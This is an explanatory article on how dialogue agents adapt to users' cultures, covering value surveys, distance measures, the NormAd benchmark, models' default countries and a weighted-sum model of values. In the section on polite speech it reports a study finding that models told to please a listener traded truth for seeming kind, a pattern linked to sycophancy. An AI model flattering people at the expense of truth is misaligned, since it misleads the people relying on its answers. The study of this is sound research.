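# Cultural adaptation in dialogue agents: what it means for an agent to adapt its values to a user's culture

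## Background: culture, values and the defaults of a dialogue agent

A dialogue agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer system that converses with people over several turns. Most dialogue agents today consist of a language model, which is a program that produces text, together with written instructions and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. People all over the world use them, and many ask for advice as well as information, such as how to turn down an invitation, whether to lend money to a cousin, or what to study. The right answer may depend on where the person lives and what the people around them expect. Cultural adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour in response to the culture of the user or the situation. The agent may change only its manners, apply the same values differently to suit the circumstances, or change the values themselves.

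Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, imagine a college student who asks an assistant for career advice. To give a useful reply, the assistant has to weigh financial security, personal fulfilment and family expectations, even if it mentions none of them. An agent's default is the weighting it uses when it knows nothing about the student's background.

### Where an agent's conduct comes from

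Four things determine how a dialogue agent behaves: pretraining on text, later training on desired answers, written instructions, and the conversation itself.

In pretraining, a developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text in keeping with what came before, whether that is a guide to mourning customs in Ghana or an American advice column. It also picks up facts about many cultures, though unevenly. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Which Humans?* that people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are less likely to be literate or online, and so write less of the text that developers collect.

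Pretraining includes no rule for when to act on those facts, because it scores a model only on how well it predicts text. A model can learn to predict both a sentence reporting that parents in some community choose their children's careers and a sentence urging readers to follow their passion, and still have no policy for answering a student who asks what to do. Training on more languages does not supply that policy either. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and concludes that cultural competence does not arise automatically from multilingual scale.

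Later training gives the model something like a policy. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The model thereby learns the raters' sense of what is helpful, polite or balanced. This stage has its own effect, in addition to any skew already in the training text. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites earlier work by Rozado in which most conversational models gave left-leaning answers on political tests, while their base versions stayed comparatively neutral. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) reports that, across nine open models, later training raised agreement with US opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil.

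Next, whoever deploys the agent places written instructions before the conversation, often hidden from the user, that set out the agent's role, tone and limits. The user's messages then introduce a language, some circumstances and a request. The instructions and messages don't change the model's weights, but they do change the input it uses to produce a reply. Here, an agent's default behaviour means what it does when neither the instructions nor the conversation contains any cultural information.

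### Culture, norms and values

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of culture. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) cites a 1952 count of 164 definitions. For research on language technology, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, propose a working definition of culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from people's interactions within a society and evolve with them. On this definition, a culture belongs to a group and changes over time, both of which are easy to overlook in a table of national scores.

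A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a kind of situation, for example that guests take off their shoes at the door or that a junior colleague does not use the director's first name. A value is a consideration, such as honesty or family duty, that counts for or against an action. People can share a value but follow different norms. Two families may both value respect for elders, but children in one show it by keeping quiet at dinner, while children in the other show it by joining the conversation. Liu and colleagues, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, add that people rank their values by importance, so groups can share the same values but rank them differently. An agent giving advice more often has to deal with this difference in ranking. It usually knows that family expectations exist and has to work out how much they should count.

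Research on a language model's answers can leave open the disputed question of whether the model can hold values at all. Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They judge this from the response and make no claim about what happens inside the model. If a user complains of being in the wrong role at work and the agent suggests reshaping the role, they record "personal agency"; if it suggests using the time to build new skills, they record "professional growth". Values in this sense are *expressed values*. They found 3,307 different expressed values in 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, and filial piety was among the many that appeared rarely. A Claude model did the labelling, but human reviewers judged the labels accurate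 98.8% of the time.

### Why a country usually stands in for a culture

Researchers seldom measure culture directly. Of the 90 papers that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed, 37 used geographical region as a substitute for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. Region very often meant country.

There are decent reasons to use country as a stand-in for culture. Schools, laws, media and welfare systems shape values, and they mostly stop at national borders, or did for most of history. Convenience matters at least as much, since ready-made national scores have existed for decades. Taras and colleagues argue that the substitution is sound only if people within a country hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones. They tested this on 558 studies and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lay within countries.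 Some borders also never followed a cultural boundary. British administrators, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two adjoining colonies.

Country is still useful, since a fifth of the variation is a lot to learn from one fact about a person. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examines a related question using data from 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, nearly all of them European. It measures how closely each respondent's answers matched those of each of ten commercial models. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in that match, depending on the model. This was at least about as much as 15 personal characteristics explained together, including education, income and religion. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained less of the variation for most of the models. Country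 may therefore be a better guide to people's opinions on public questions than to their personal values.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) object in *Culture is Not Trivia* that national boundaries hide differences within countries and that fixed benchmarks become outdated as cultures change. Their criticism is strongest when a system applies a national average to an individual. A country's score is a reasonable first guess about a stranger, but it describes individuals poorly.

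### The measuring instruments

The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international survey of moral, religious and political attitudes, repeated since 1981. Interviewers ask representative samples of adults multiple-choice questions, mostly face to face in their homes. The European Values Study shares a core set of these questions. The joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The WVS began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026. The survey's fame is a drawback for research on language models. Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models were trained on both the questions and the published results, which is partly why they chose a different survey.

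The Hofstede dimensions reduce a national culture to six scores, each running roughly from 0 to 100. As Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* explains them, they are:

- individualism: how far people feel independent of larger groups;
- power distance: how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal;
- masculinity: how far a society endorses the use of force, along with sharply different emotional roles for men and women;
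- uncertainty avoidance: anxiety in the face of the unknown and a wish for fixed habits;
- long-term orientation: a view of the world as always changing, so that one must prepare for the future;
- indulgence: a view of enjoyment and freedom as good, where a restrained society puts duty first.

According to the same page, the results are like rough "climate maps", and the numbers mean nothing in themselves. Hofstede also insisted that the model is only suitable for comparing nations. An agent that assumes a user is deferential because their country scores high makes the mistake he warned against.

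The Inglehart-Welzel map places whole societies along two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are from kinship obligations in planning their lives. Answers to ten survey questions determine a society's position, and *Inglehart's values* sorts the questions by axis. Those for the traditional–secular axis cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn at home. Those for the survival–self-expression axis cover happiness, signing petitions, homosexuality, trust in others and national priorities, such as keeping order or protecting free speech.

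Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces the ten answers to two coordinates by finding the weighted sums that capture the most variation between respondents. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used it to rebuild the map, then rescaled the two sums with the survey association's formulas (1.81 times the first plus 0.38, and 1.61 times the second minus 0.01). A country's position is the average over its respondents. The two axes together captured 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so two societies that are close together on the map can still disagree about a lot.

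### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

A researcher can place a language model on the same map by asking it the same ten questions and applying the same weights. The model's cultural distance from a country is then the straight-line distance between their points. This measure is easy to understand, but it can mislead because each point is an average.

Suppose a survey asks whether divorce is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and half of a country answers 1 and the other half 10. The mean is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half has the same mean, so comparing means would show a perfect match, even though the model never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave.

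To avoid this, many researchers compare whole distributions, usually with the Wasserstein distance. One can picture the answers as piles of earth along the scale and ask how much shovelling would turn the model's piles into the country's: the share of answers moved, multiplied by the number of steps. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for ordered answers,

W = Σ |F_model(r) − F_country(r)|,

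where F(r) is the share of answers at or below option r and the sum runs over all the options. Dividing by the greatest possible distance, here 9, puts the result between 0 and 1. In the divorce example, half of the answers must move four steps down and half four steps up, so W is 4, or 0.44 after division.

Where the options have no natural order, the same paper uses total variation distance, the smallest share of answers that would have to change category for the two distributions to coincide. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) instead scores similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, another measure that takes no account of order. The choice makes a difference, as four imaginary models set against the divided country show:

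| Model's answers | Gap between means | Wasserstein (0 to 1) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 2, half 9 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Half 5, half 6 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Total variation is the same for the near miss in the second row and the evasive middle answer in the third, but the Wasserstein distance distinguishes them. It is also 0.50 for any model that always gives the same answer, because no single answer can represent a divided country.

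To estimate a model's distribution of answers, some researchers read off the probability it assigns to each option, while others ask the same question many times and count the replies. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and compared the most frequent reply with each respondent's answer separately. With this method, a moderate answer is never very far from any respondent's. The two models with the highest overall scores in their study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model, were also the two that tended to answer at mid-scale. All of these methods measure how closely a model's questionnaire answers resemble a population's, which may not reflect how an agent treats a person who asks for help.

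### The Western default of 2023 and 2024

Researchers using these tools soon found that the models of the time answered most like people in a particular part of the world. Atari and colleagues put the WVS questions to OpenAI's GPT, collected 1,000 replies to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, resemblance to GPT tended to fall as that distance grew (a correlation of −0.70). Some patterns in GPT's answers were outside the range of every human population, so "Western" is a more accurate description of the populations GPT most resembled than of GPT itself.

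Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models, released up to May 2024, on the cultural map and found all five nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but their positions between traditional and secular values varied. They could only suggest causes: English prompts, the balance of the training text, or the values of a US-based development team.

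Later evidence fits poorly with the idea that a model simply reflects the values of its makers' country. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three small open models, from the United States, Poland and China, by having them answer as people of a given country, age, sex and education. None did best on its home population, and the Chinese model did worst on the Chinese population. Newer models still show the Western tilt. In a 2026 study of 30 countries by Wightman and colleagues, ten models, including GPT-5.5, matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst. Across the whole sample, they matched richer and more educated people better than poorer and less educated ones.

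## How adapting to a culture differs from knowing about it

A model whose survey answers match Swedes better than Bulgarians may lack knowledge about Bulgaria, or it may have enough knowledge but not use it unless someone asks. A quiz can test whether the knowledge is missing. CulturalBench, for example, has human-written multiple-choice questions covering 45 regions of the world and 17 topics. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) recounts the original finding that models fell far short of human performance on CulturalBench, especially on under-represented regions.

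A quiz of this kind measures cultural knowledge, meaning what a model can correctly report about a culture. A model could get every question right and still advise all its users the same way. Adaptation also requires that the knowledge change what the model does.

### NormAd: one scene, three amounts of information

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, tried to measure that further step. They describe an everyday scene without naming a place, then ask the model whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable. The model answers yes, no or neither. Each scene appears three times, with a different amount of cultural information each time. In one of them, Sarah eats with her left hand:

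- With an explicit rule, the prompt includes the instruction to avoid eating with the left hand. The model only has to compare what Sarah did with the rule.
- With a value and a country, the prompt mentions "hygiene in dining" and India. The model has to work out which Indian dining custom the value refers to.
- With a country alone, the prompt mentions only India. The model has to recall the custom unaided and see that it applies to Sarah.

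The right answer is "no" every time.

Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with communities around the world. They had GPT-4 Turbo turn the norms into scenes about eating, visiting, giving gifts and basic etiquette. After filtering, 2,633 scenes from 75 countries remained. In some scenes the character follows a norm, in others the character breaks one, and in neutral scenes the norm has no bearing on what happens. One neutral scene pairs a norm about complimenting the food with a story about a man who shares his lunch with an unexpected guest, so the right answer is "neither".

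### Scores in 2024 and in 2026

The models of 2024 did poorly even when they were given the rule. The best scored below 82% according to the published summary, which excludes GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 87.6%, but it had an unfair advantage because it had helped to generate the scenes. Two graduate students scored 95.6% on 480 of the scenes. Given only a value and a country, the three best models scored between 59% and 63%, although the published summary gives a figure under 60%. People from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% on scenes from their own countries, though the sample was only 12 scenes per country. Given only a country, the best models scored between 51% and 56%.

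Models recognised acceptable behaviour more reliably than violations, which Rao and colleagues attribute to a general tendency to agree. Neutral scenes were harder still, and the better models got only 42% of them right when given the rule, compared with 98% for people.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test on seven models, using a corrected set of 2,615 scenes. The two strongest scored as follows:

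| Model | Information given | All scenes | Acceptable | Violations | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rule | 92.8% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| | Value and country | 71.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 14.7% |
| | Country | 65.3% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rule | 89.5% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| | Value and country | 62.6% | 96.5% | 73.9% | 10.2% |
| | Country | 55.9% | 96.5% | 62.3% | 1.0% |

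When given the rule, both models now recognise violations about as well as acceptable behaviour. When given only a country, Gemini 3.8 Flash still catches most violations, while GPT-5.6 Luna misses more than a third. These results can only be roughly compared with those from 2024. A small Mistral model scored 81.8% with the rule in the original study and 74.5% in the new one, so differences in the scenes, prompt or model version must account for several points.

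When the prompt names only a country, overall scores look little better than in 2024, but most of the remaining errors are on neutral scenes (about 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 68% for GPT-5.6 Luna). Singh and colleagues trace the trouble with neutral scenes to a flaw in the design. A scene is labelled neutral because a particular rule is irrelevant to it, but a prompt that names only the country doesn't include that rule. In one neutral scene, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. The rule behind the label is about dressing neatly, but the prompt mentions only Peru. Someone given that prompt would sensibly call the guest's behaviour acceptable and be marked wrong. The published figures imply that, excluding neutral scenes, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged about 94% of scenes correctly from the country's name alone, and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80%.

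This doesn't fully explain the low neutral scores at the middle level, where the value hints at the missing rule and people did well. Those scores are low partly because the prompt never defines "neither". When Singh and colleagues added a one-clause definition, average success on neutral scenes across the seven models rose from 14% to 50%. A clause that only allowed the answer, without defining it, raised success to 35%. However, the definition also lowered accuracy on the other scenes by 13 points.

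Singh and colleagues therefore recommend scoring separately whether an agent can tell that a norm applies to an act and whether it can tell that the act conforms to the norm. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the country prompt replaced the rule prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score for judging whether a norm applies fell from 0.81 to 0.15, but its score for judging conformity fell only from 0.97 to 0.88.

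### Judging a scene and acting on a norm

A model that judges Sarah correctly has done more than recite a custom, because it had to connect the custom with a particular act. But when the model is given the rule, the task involves little adaptation to Indian culture. Rao and colleagues themselves compare that version to a test of whether one text follows from another.

The other two versions depend on cultural knowledge, but each scene has one country and one correct label. A good score therefore can't show that the model would judge the same scene differently in another country, which would be more direct evidence of adaptation. The question also points out the act that matters, whereas an agent helping someone plan a dinner in Delhi has to notice for itself that using the left hand may be an issue, and then decide whether to mention it. If the user is Dutch, the user's culture differs from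 the culture of the situation, and NormAd covers only the situation.

NormAd is best understood as a test of applied knowledge. An agent needs this knowledge to adapt, but having it isn't enough. Models can infer a user's cultural context and still not use it in their replies, according to *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026).

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to what a dialogue agent does. It uses 48 short exchanges, one for each combination of six situations, such as offering food or discussing one's achievements, and eight relationships, such as boss and employee. In one, a friend asks what changed after a failed exam, and the five possible replies have the same content but range in style from proud to humble. Three people from each of eight countries chose the reply that best fitted their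 own norms. Models then chose a reply for a named country, and a choice counted as correct if it fell within a range around the human choices. GPT-5-mini scored 72.9% for the Netherlands and 43.8% for India. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.8% for the United States and 45.8% for both India and Japan.

These differences are less reliable than they look. With 48 exchanges, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The accepted range can also be wide. In one example from Havaldar and colleagues, it includes three of the five replies, so a random choice would be right 60% of the time. The test also involves little conversation, since the model picks one ready-made reply to one fixed remark. *CultureConverse* (2026) describes a fuller simulation for East and Southeast Asia, in which an artificial user has a hidden goal. The user reveals relevant details gradually over several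 turns, so the assistant has to adjust as it learns more.

Researchers also use "cultural adaptation" to mean rewriting a text for readers in another culture. Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024), in *Translating Across Cultures*, had models rewrite dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience, keeping it in English. Annotators in India first marked references that would seem foreign there, such as graham crackers and Thanksgiving. A good rewrite replaces these references, reads naturally and avoids offence, while preserving the original meaning. The task requires a lot of cultural knowledge, but it changes only the text the user supplies. A model that does it well could still give an Indian student the same career advice it gives everyone else.

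### Cultures that nobody tested

A benchmark can't cover the culture of everyone an agent will meet, however many countries it lists. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, think this makes the usual tests the wrong target. By their definition, a culture can be as narrow as the dog lovers of Albuquerque, and it keeps changing.

Saha and colleagues make the argument with a thought experiment adapted from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two pairs of friends are split between two islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns how each pair talks, then cuts the cable and impersonates the friends on the far side. Later a storm strands a third pair, whose conversations the octopus has never heard. It could turn the newcomer away, which would be unfair, or reply in the style of the earlier pairs, which would soon sound wrong. It could go back to listening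 at fixed intervals, much as developers retrain models on new cultural data, but newcomers can arrive at any time. They favour a fourth option, in which the octopus notices that this person talks differently, keeps the conversation going and learns from it quickly.

They call the corresponding ability in an AI system *meta-cultural competence* and divide it into two parts. One is variational awareness, a sense of how much a practice varies between groups. The other is the ability to tell the user what information the system lacks and to get it without asking too much of them.

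The first part lends itself to measurement. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left. Entropy expresses the uncertainty in such a split:

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d),

where p(d) is the probability of answer d. If the question doesn't name a country, H is about 0.92 bits. If it names Kenya, the answer is certainly "left" and H is 0. A model with variational awareness should show the same drop in its own uncertainty. Saha and colleagues average the drop over n countries:

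Δ = (1/n) Σ [H(no country) − H(country i)].

A positive Δ means that naming a country makes the model more certain, as it should.

Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 25 questions about everyday customs in five countries. Naming the United States reduced the model's uncertainty on 48% of the questions, while naming Iran reduced it on only 24%. Yet the model answered more questions correctly about Iran (44%) than about the United States (36%). They present this as a demonstration, and one small model can't establish a general pattern. It does show that a model can adapt more to one country while knowing more about another, and that a test of correct answers alone would not detect the difference.

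However, variational awareness can't replace knowledge. An agent may be aware that table manners vary, but it still has to know, or find out, whether this user's hosts mind a guest eating with the left hand. An agent that knows little has to ask many questions, and Saha and colleagues leave open how to test whether a system asks them well.

### Which country a model picks when nobody names one

If an agent neither recognises the gap nor asks about it, it falls back on a default. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for such defaults with 1,320 open questions on 66 subjects, in 24 languages. In a typical question, they asked what values shape family life in an unspecified place and instructed the model to choose the place. Because no answer is wrong, the results reflect a model's inclinations more than the accuracy of its knowledge.

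The eight models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official, in 43% to 78% of cases depending on the model. The tendency was strongest in Assamese (83%) and weakest in English (31%). When they chose other countries, five models picked Japan most often, two picked the United States, and one picked both equally often. Japan came up 2,893 times across 10,560 answers in English, but the United States came up more often on geography and economics.

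Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared the base and assistant versions of eight open models, this time only in English. The base versions already mentioned the United States often, but spread their answers more evenly across countries. After further training, the answers of seven of the eight were more concentrated and leaned more towards Japan and the United States, even though six of them mentioned more countries. In a separate family of models with published intermediate versions, most of the shift came when developers trained the models on examples of good answers. Base models and assistants respond differently to any prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

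A model can favor Japanese examples without holding Japanese values. GPT-4o's survey answers place it far from Japan on the cultural map, and an American magazine editor looking for an interesting tradition might also choose a Japanese one. The study shows which countries a model mentions first when it is free to choose, but not how well it would answer a question about Ghana or whose norms it would apply to a Ghanaian user.

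Other ways of measuring the default give other countries. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, choose among options from 12 cultures with no information about the user. British and American options together took about 35% of the choices, compared with the 17% expected from an even split. Yet in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, stating that the user was from the United States changed two models' answers more often than naming any other country did, which is evidence against an American default. A claim about a model's default culture therefore needs to specify the task.

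A model can contain information about many cultures and still default to a few of them. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B to identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from. The classifier scored 53.2%, against 4.5% by chance, so the model's internal activity carries a good deal of information about different cultures. Yet when prompts named no culture, 60% of the model's responses most closely matched either the United States or the United Kingdom. Adding facts about Egypt or Turkey would do little to change this default, so a developer would have to change how the model responds when a prompt leaves the culture open.

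*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that when a question about law or public institutions doesn't mention a country, chatbots assume one based on the language of the question. A Portuguese speaker in Canada who asks about income tax in Portuguese could get an answer that accurately describes another country's rules.

### Whether better language ability brings closer values

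If a model's answers depend on the language it is prompted in, a better command of Danish might bring them closer to Danish values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine ten random people's views on a topic, without specifying a country, and recorded the share in favour. They then correlated these shares with those in the World Values Survey across many topics, and checked whether models that scored higher on language benchmarks also matched the survey more closely.

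Whether models with better language ability also had closer values depended on the developer. Among Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, they did in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, they did only in English. The relationship was negative in Dutch and too weak to distinguish from zero in Danish and Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help up to a certain level, after which other things matter more.

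Self-consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when given the same topics again, predicted closeness to the survey better than language ability did. This is partly for a statistical reason, since answers that vary at random from one attempt to the next can't correlate strongly with any population's views. A newer model may therefore appear to have moved closer to Danish values when its answers have only become more consistent. Even the best correlations were only around 0.4.

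Writing in a country's language also did not guarantee that a model expressed that country's values. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion, and in Danish, three of the six were closer to American than to Danish opinion. None showed an American tilt in Portuguese. All six models are now old, and four European languages are a narrow sample, so the exact pattern may not hold today. The results are still evidence against assuming that a model that writes fluent Dutch will, by default, answer as Dutch people would.

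## What could change when an agent adapts its values

Answering the way Dutch people do could mean using a Dutch tone, allowing for Dutch circumstances or making Dutch moral judgements. To see how these differ, suppose a user is offered a job abroad, but her relatives expect adult children to live with their ageing parents. She asks an agent whether to accept. By default, the agent would tell people in her position to take the job, in a few brisk sentences about pay and experience. Her culture could change that answer in at least five ways.

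### Five ways to adapt one answer

The mildest change is in manner. The agent might address her formally, ask about her parents before mentioning the contract, and leave its recommendation to the end, but it would still advise her to go. Manners are fairly easy to adapt once somebody explains them. Brandeis University's *Remapping your cultural clout* reports a talk by Andrew Molinsky, who studies how people adjust their behaviour abroad. He gave the example of receiving a business card in Japan, which involves taking it in both hands, reading it slowly and laying it carefully on a flat surface, and added that most cross-cultural difficulties are much trickier.

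The agent could also keep the same value but act on it differently. Out of concern for the parents' welfare, it may usually suggest weekly calls and money for a carer. In a community where hiring a stranger looks like abandonment, the same concern might lead it to suggest that a brother move in, or that the parents go with her. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked whether nations differ more in the behaviour people associate with a value than in how important people think the value is. In their first study, of 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, they found several meaningful differences in the behaviour.

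Choosing the right act takes knowledge as well as goodwill. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded by her airline in Dallas, rings an old college friend and happily accepts a bed for the night. If she were stranded in Tokyo, she would hesitate to ring a friend there. She would want to see him just as much and be just as anxious not to impose, but she wouldn't know whether a sudden call was welcome or whether it would oblige him to entertain her.

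Local consequences and the user's own commitments could reverse the advice without any change in the agent's values. Perhaps her parents have no pension and live hours from the nearest care home. Perhaps her relatives would stop speaking to her if she left, or she promised her mother that she would stay. An agent could give these facts the same importance it would give them for anyone, and conclude that she should turn the job down.

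Alternatively, the agent could report local moral views without endorsing them. It might tell her that most people in her community think it wrong to leave ageing parents, and that some younger people disagree. That statement can be accurate or inaccurate about what people believe. But the wording has to show whose opinion it is, because "Leaving would be disrespectful" could be a report of what her aunts think or the agent's own judgement.

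Finally, the agent could move its own verdict towards the one common in the user's culture. It would tell this user that she ought to stay because her duty to her parents outweighs her career. It would tell a user from another culture, whose family situation, promises and career prospects were the same, that she ought to go. The circumstances have to match because different advice may otherwise come from the same values, for example if the second user's parents have a good pension and a care home nearby. Whether an agent should ever adapt its verdict is a separate question.

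### Different circumstances or different weights

A small model makes the distinction exact. Suppose an agent scores each possible response by adding up how well it serves several values:

score(response, context) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(response, context).

Here vᵢ is how well the response serves value i in that context, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that value's weight relative to the other values. The agent gives the response with the highest score.

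Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that is likely to fail. An agent that values candour and respect can reply bluntly or indirectly. Where people are used to blunt comments, the blunt reply scores 0.9 for candour and 0.7 for respect, and the indirect reply scores 0.7 for candour and 0.8 for respect. Where people take bluntness as an insult, the blunt reply's score for respect drops to 0.2.

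| Setting | Weights (candour, respect) | Blunt reply | Indirect reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness is normal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Bluntness insults | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Bluntness is normal | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the agent is blunt in the first setting and indirect in the second. Its values are the same in both, and only the effect of bluntness on the listener differs. But the agent would also become indirect in the first setting if it changed its values to give respect a weight of 0.8. Someone who sees only that the agent has become indirect can't tell whether its values changed or the effect of bluntness did.

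The ambiguity applies to a wide range of agents. Suppose an agent gives candour a weight of w and respect a weight of 1 − w. It will choose the indirect reply if w is below one-third where bluntness is normal, or below three-quarters where bluntness insults people. An agent with any fixed w between one-third and three-quarters will therefore be blunt where bluntness is normal and indirect where it insults people.

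In these terms, differences in manner, choice of act and local consequences all affect v, the effect of a response in its context. Reporting local views changes what the agent asserts about the world. Only a change of verdict requires different weights.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares real models on decisions that organisations have to make, and scores both the decisions and the process behind them. In one domain, models made about equally accurate decisions even though their processes matched the organisation's policy to very different degrees. The decisions alone would not have shown which values each model was applying.

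### Tests that could tell them apart

One way to separate the explanations, which psychologists have used with people, is to spell out the circumstances and see whether the cultural difference remains. Earlier work had suggested that East Asians prefer to conform, while Americans prefer to stand out. Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008) argue in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior* that this apparent preference is a default strategy for avoiding a bad reputation when a situation is unclear. According to MindBlog (2008), participants chose from a set in which one item had a unique colour. Both Japanese and Americans tended to leave the unique item for others when they knew they were choosing first. They were more likely to take it when they knew they were choosing last, and the two groups were equally likely to do so.

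A researcher could treat the job question the same way. The prompt would state that the parents are healthy, that they have a pension and a son next door, that the relatives approve of the move, and that the user has made no promises. If the agent still tells this user to stay and a Danish user in the same position to go, a difference in weights is the better explanation. If the two answers converge, the agent was probably filling in unstated consequences, since a prompt that names only a country leaves many of them out.

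The test needs repeating because language models don't always give the highest-scoring response. If an agent chooses each reply with a probability proportional to exp(5 × score), and the blunt reply scores 0.80 and the other 0.75, it would give the blunt reply only about 56% of the time, so a single answer is weak evidence. Testers could also check whether a heavier weight on family duty carries over to other close decisions, such as whether to turn down a promotion to stay near a sick uncle.

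A second approach is to measure v separately and then work out the weights. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for polite speech. In one scene, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight phrases for the expert to say. In a separate task, the model answers yes or no when asked whether the expert thought the cake fitted each description, which shows what the model takes the phrases to mean. Murthy and colleagues use those meanings to estimate the weights on conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two.

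Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o put more weight on conveying the truth when told to be informative. When told to make the listener feel good, they put less weight on the truth and more on appearances, so they seemed kind without giving the listener's feelings more weight. Murthy and colleagues associate this pattern with sycophancy. The instructions also affected the models more than they affect people.

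The prompts varied only the speaker's goal, but the method would also work for culture. In a place where "not bad" is high praise, the task about meanings would show that, and a researcher could attribute the rest of the difference to the weights. The result on kindness suggests that an agent told to respect elders might mostly learn to sound respectful. The method needs a short list of possible replies, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that such models don't easily extend to open-ended conversation.

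We need some independent measure of v. Doubling every score for respect and halving its weight leaves all the totals the same, so no number of observed choices could distinguish the two versions.

The weighted sum also faces a philosophical objection. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose such sums to test whether a developer can steer a model between objectives. They note that many philosophers who believe in several basic values think these values are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can trade one off against another. The user's aunts may hold that no salary could justify leaving a parent. A very large weight on duty would reproduce their answer but misdescribe their reasoning, since they treat the duty as a limit on what one may consider. An agent that adopted or dropped such a limit would also be changing its values. The sum helps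 distinguish a change in circumstances from a change in values, but it isn't a full theory of either.

### Switching codes and keeping a culture

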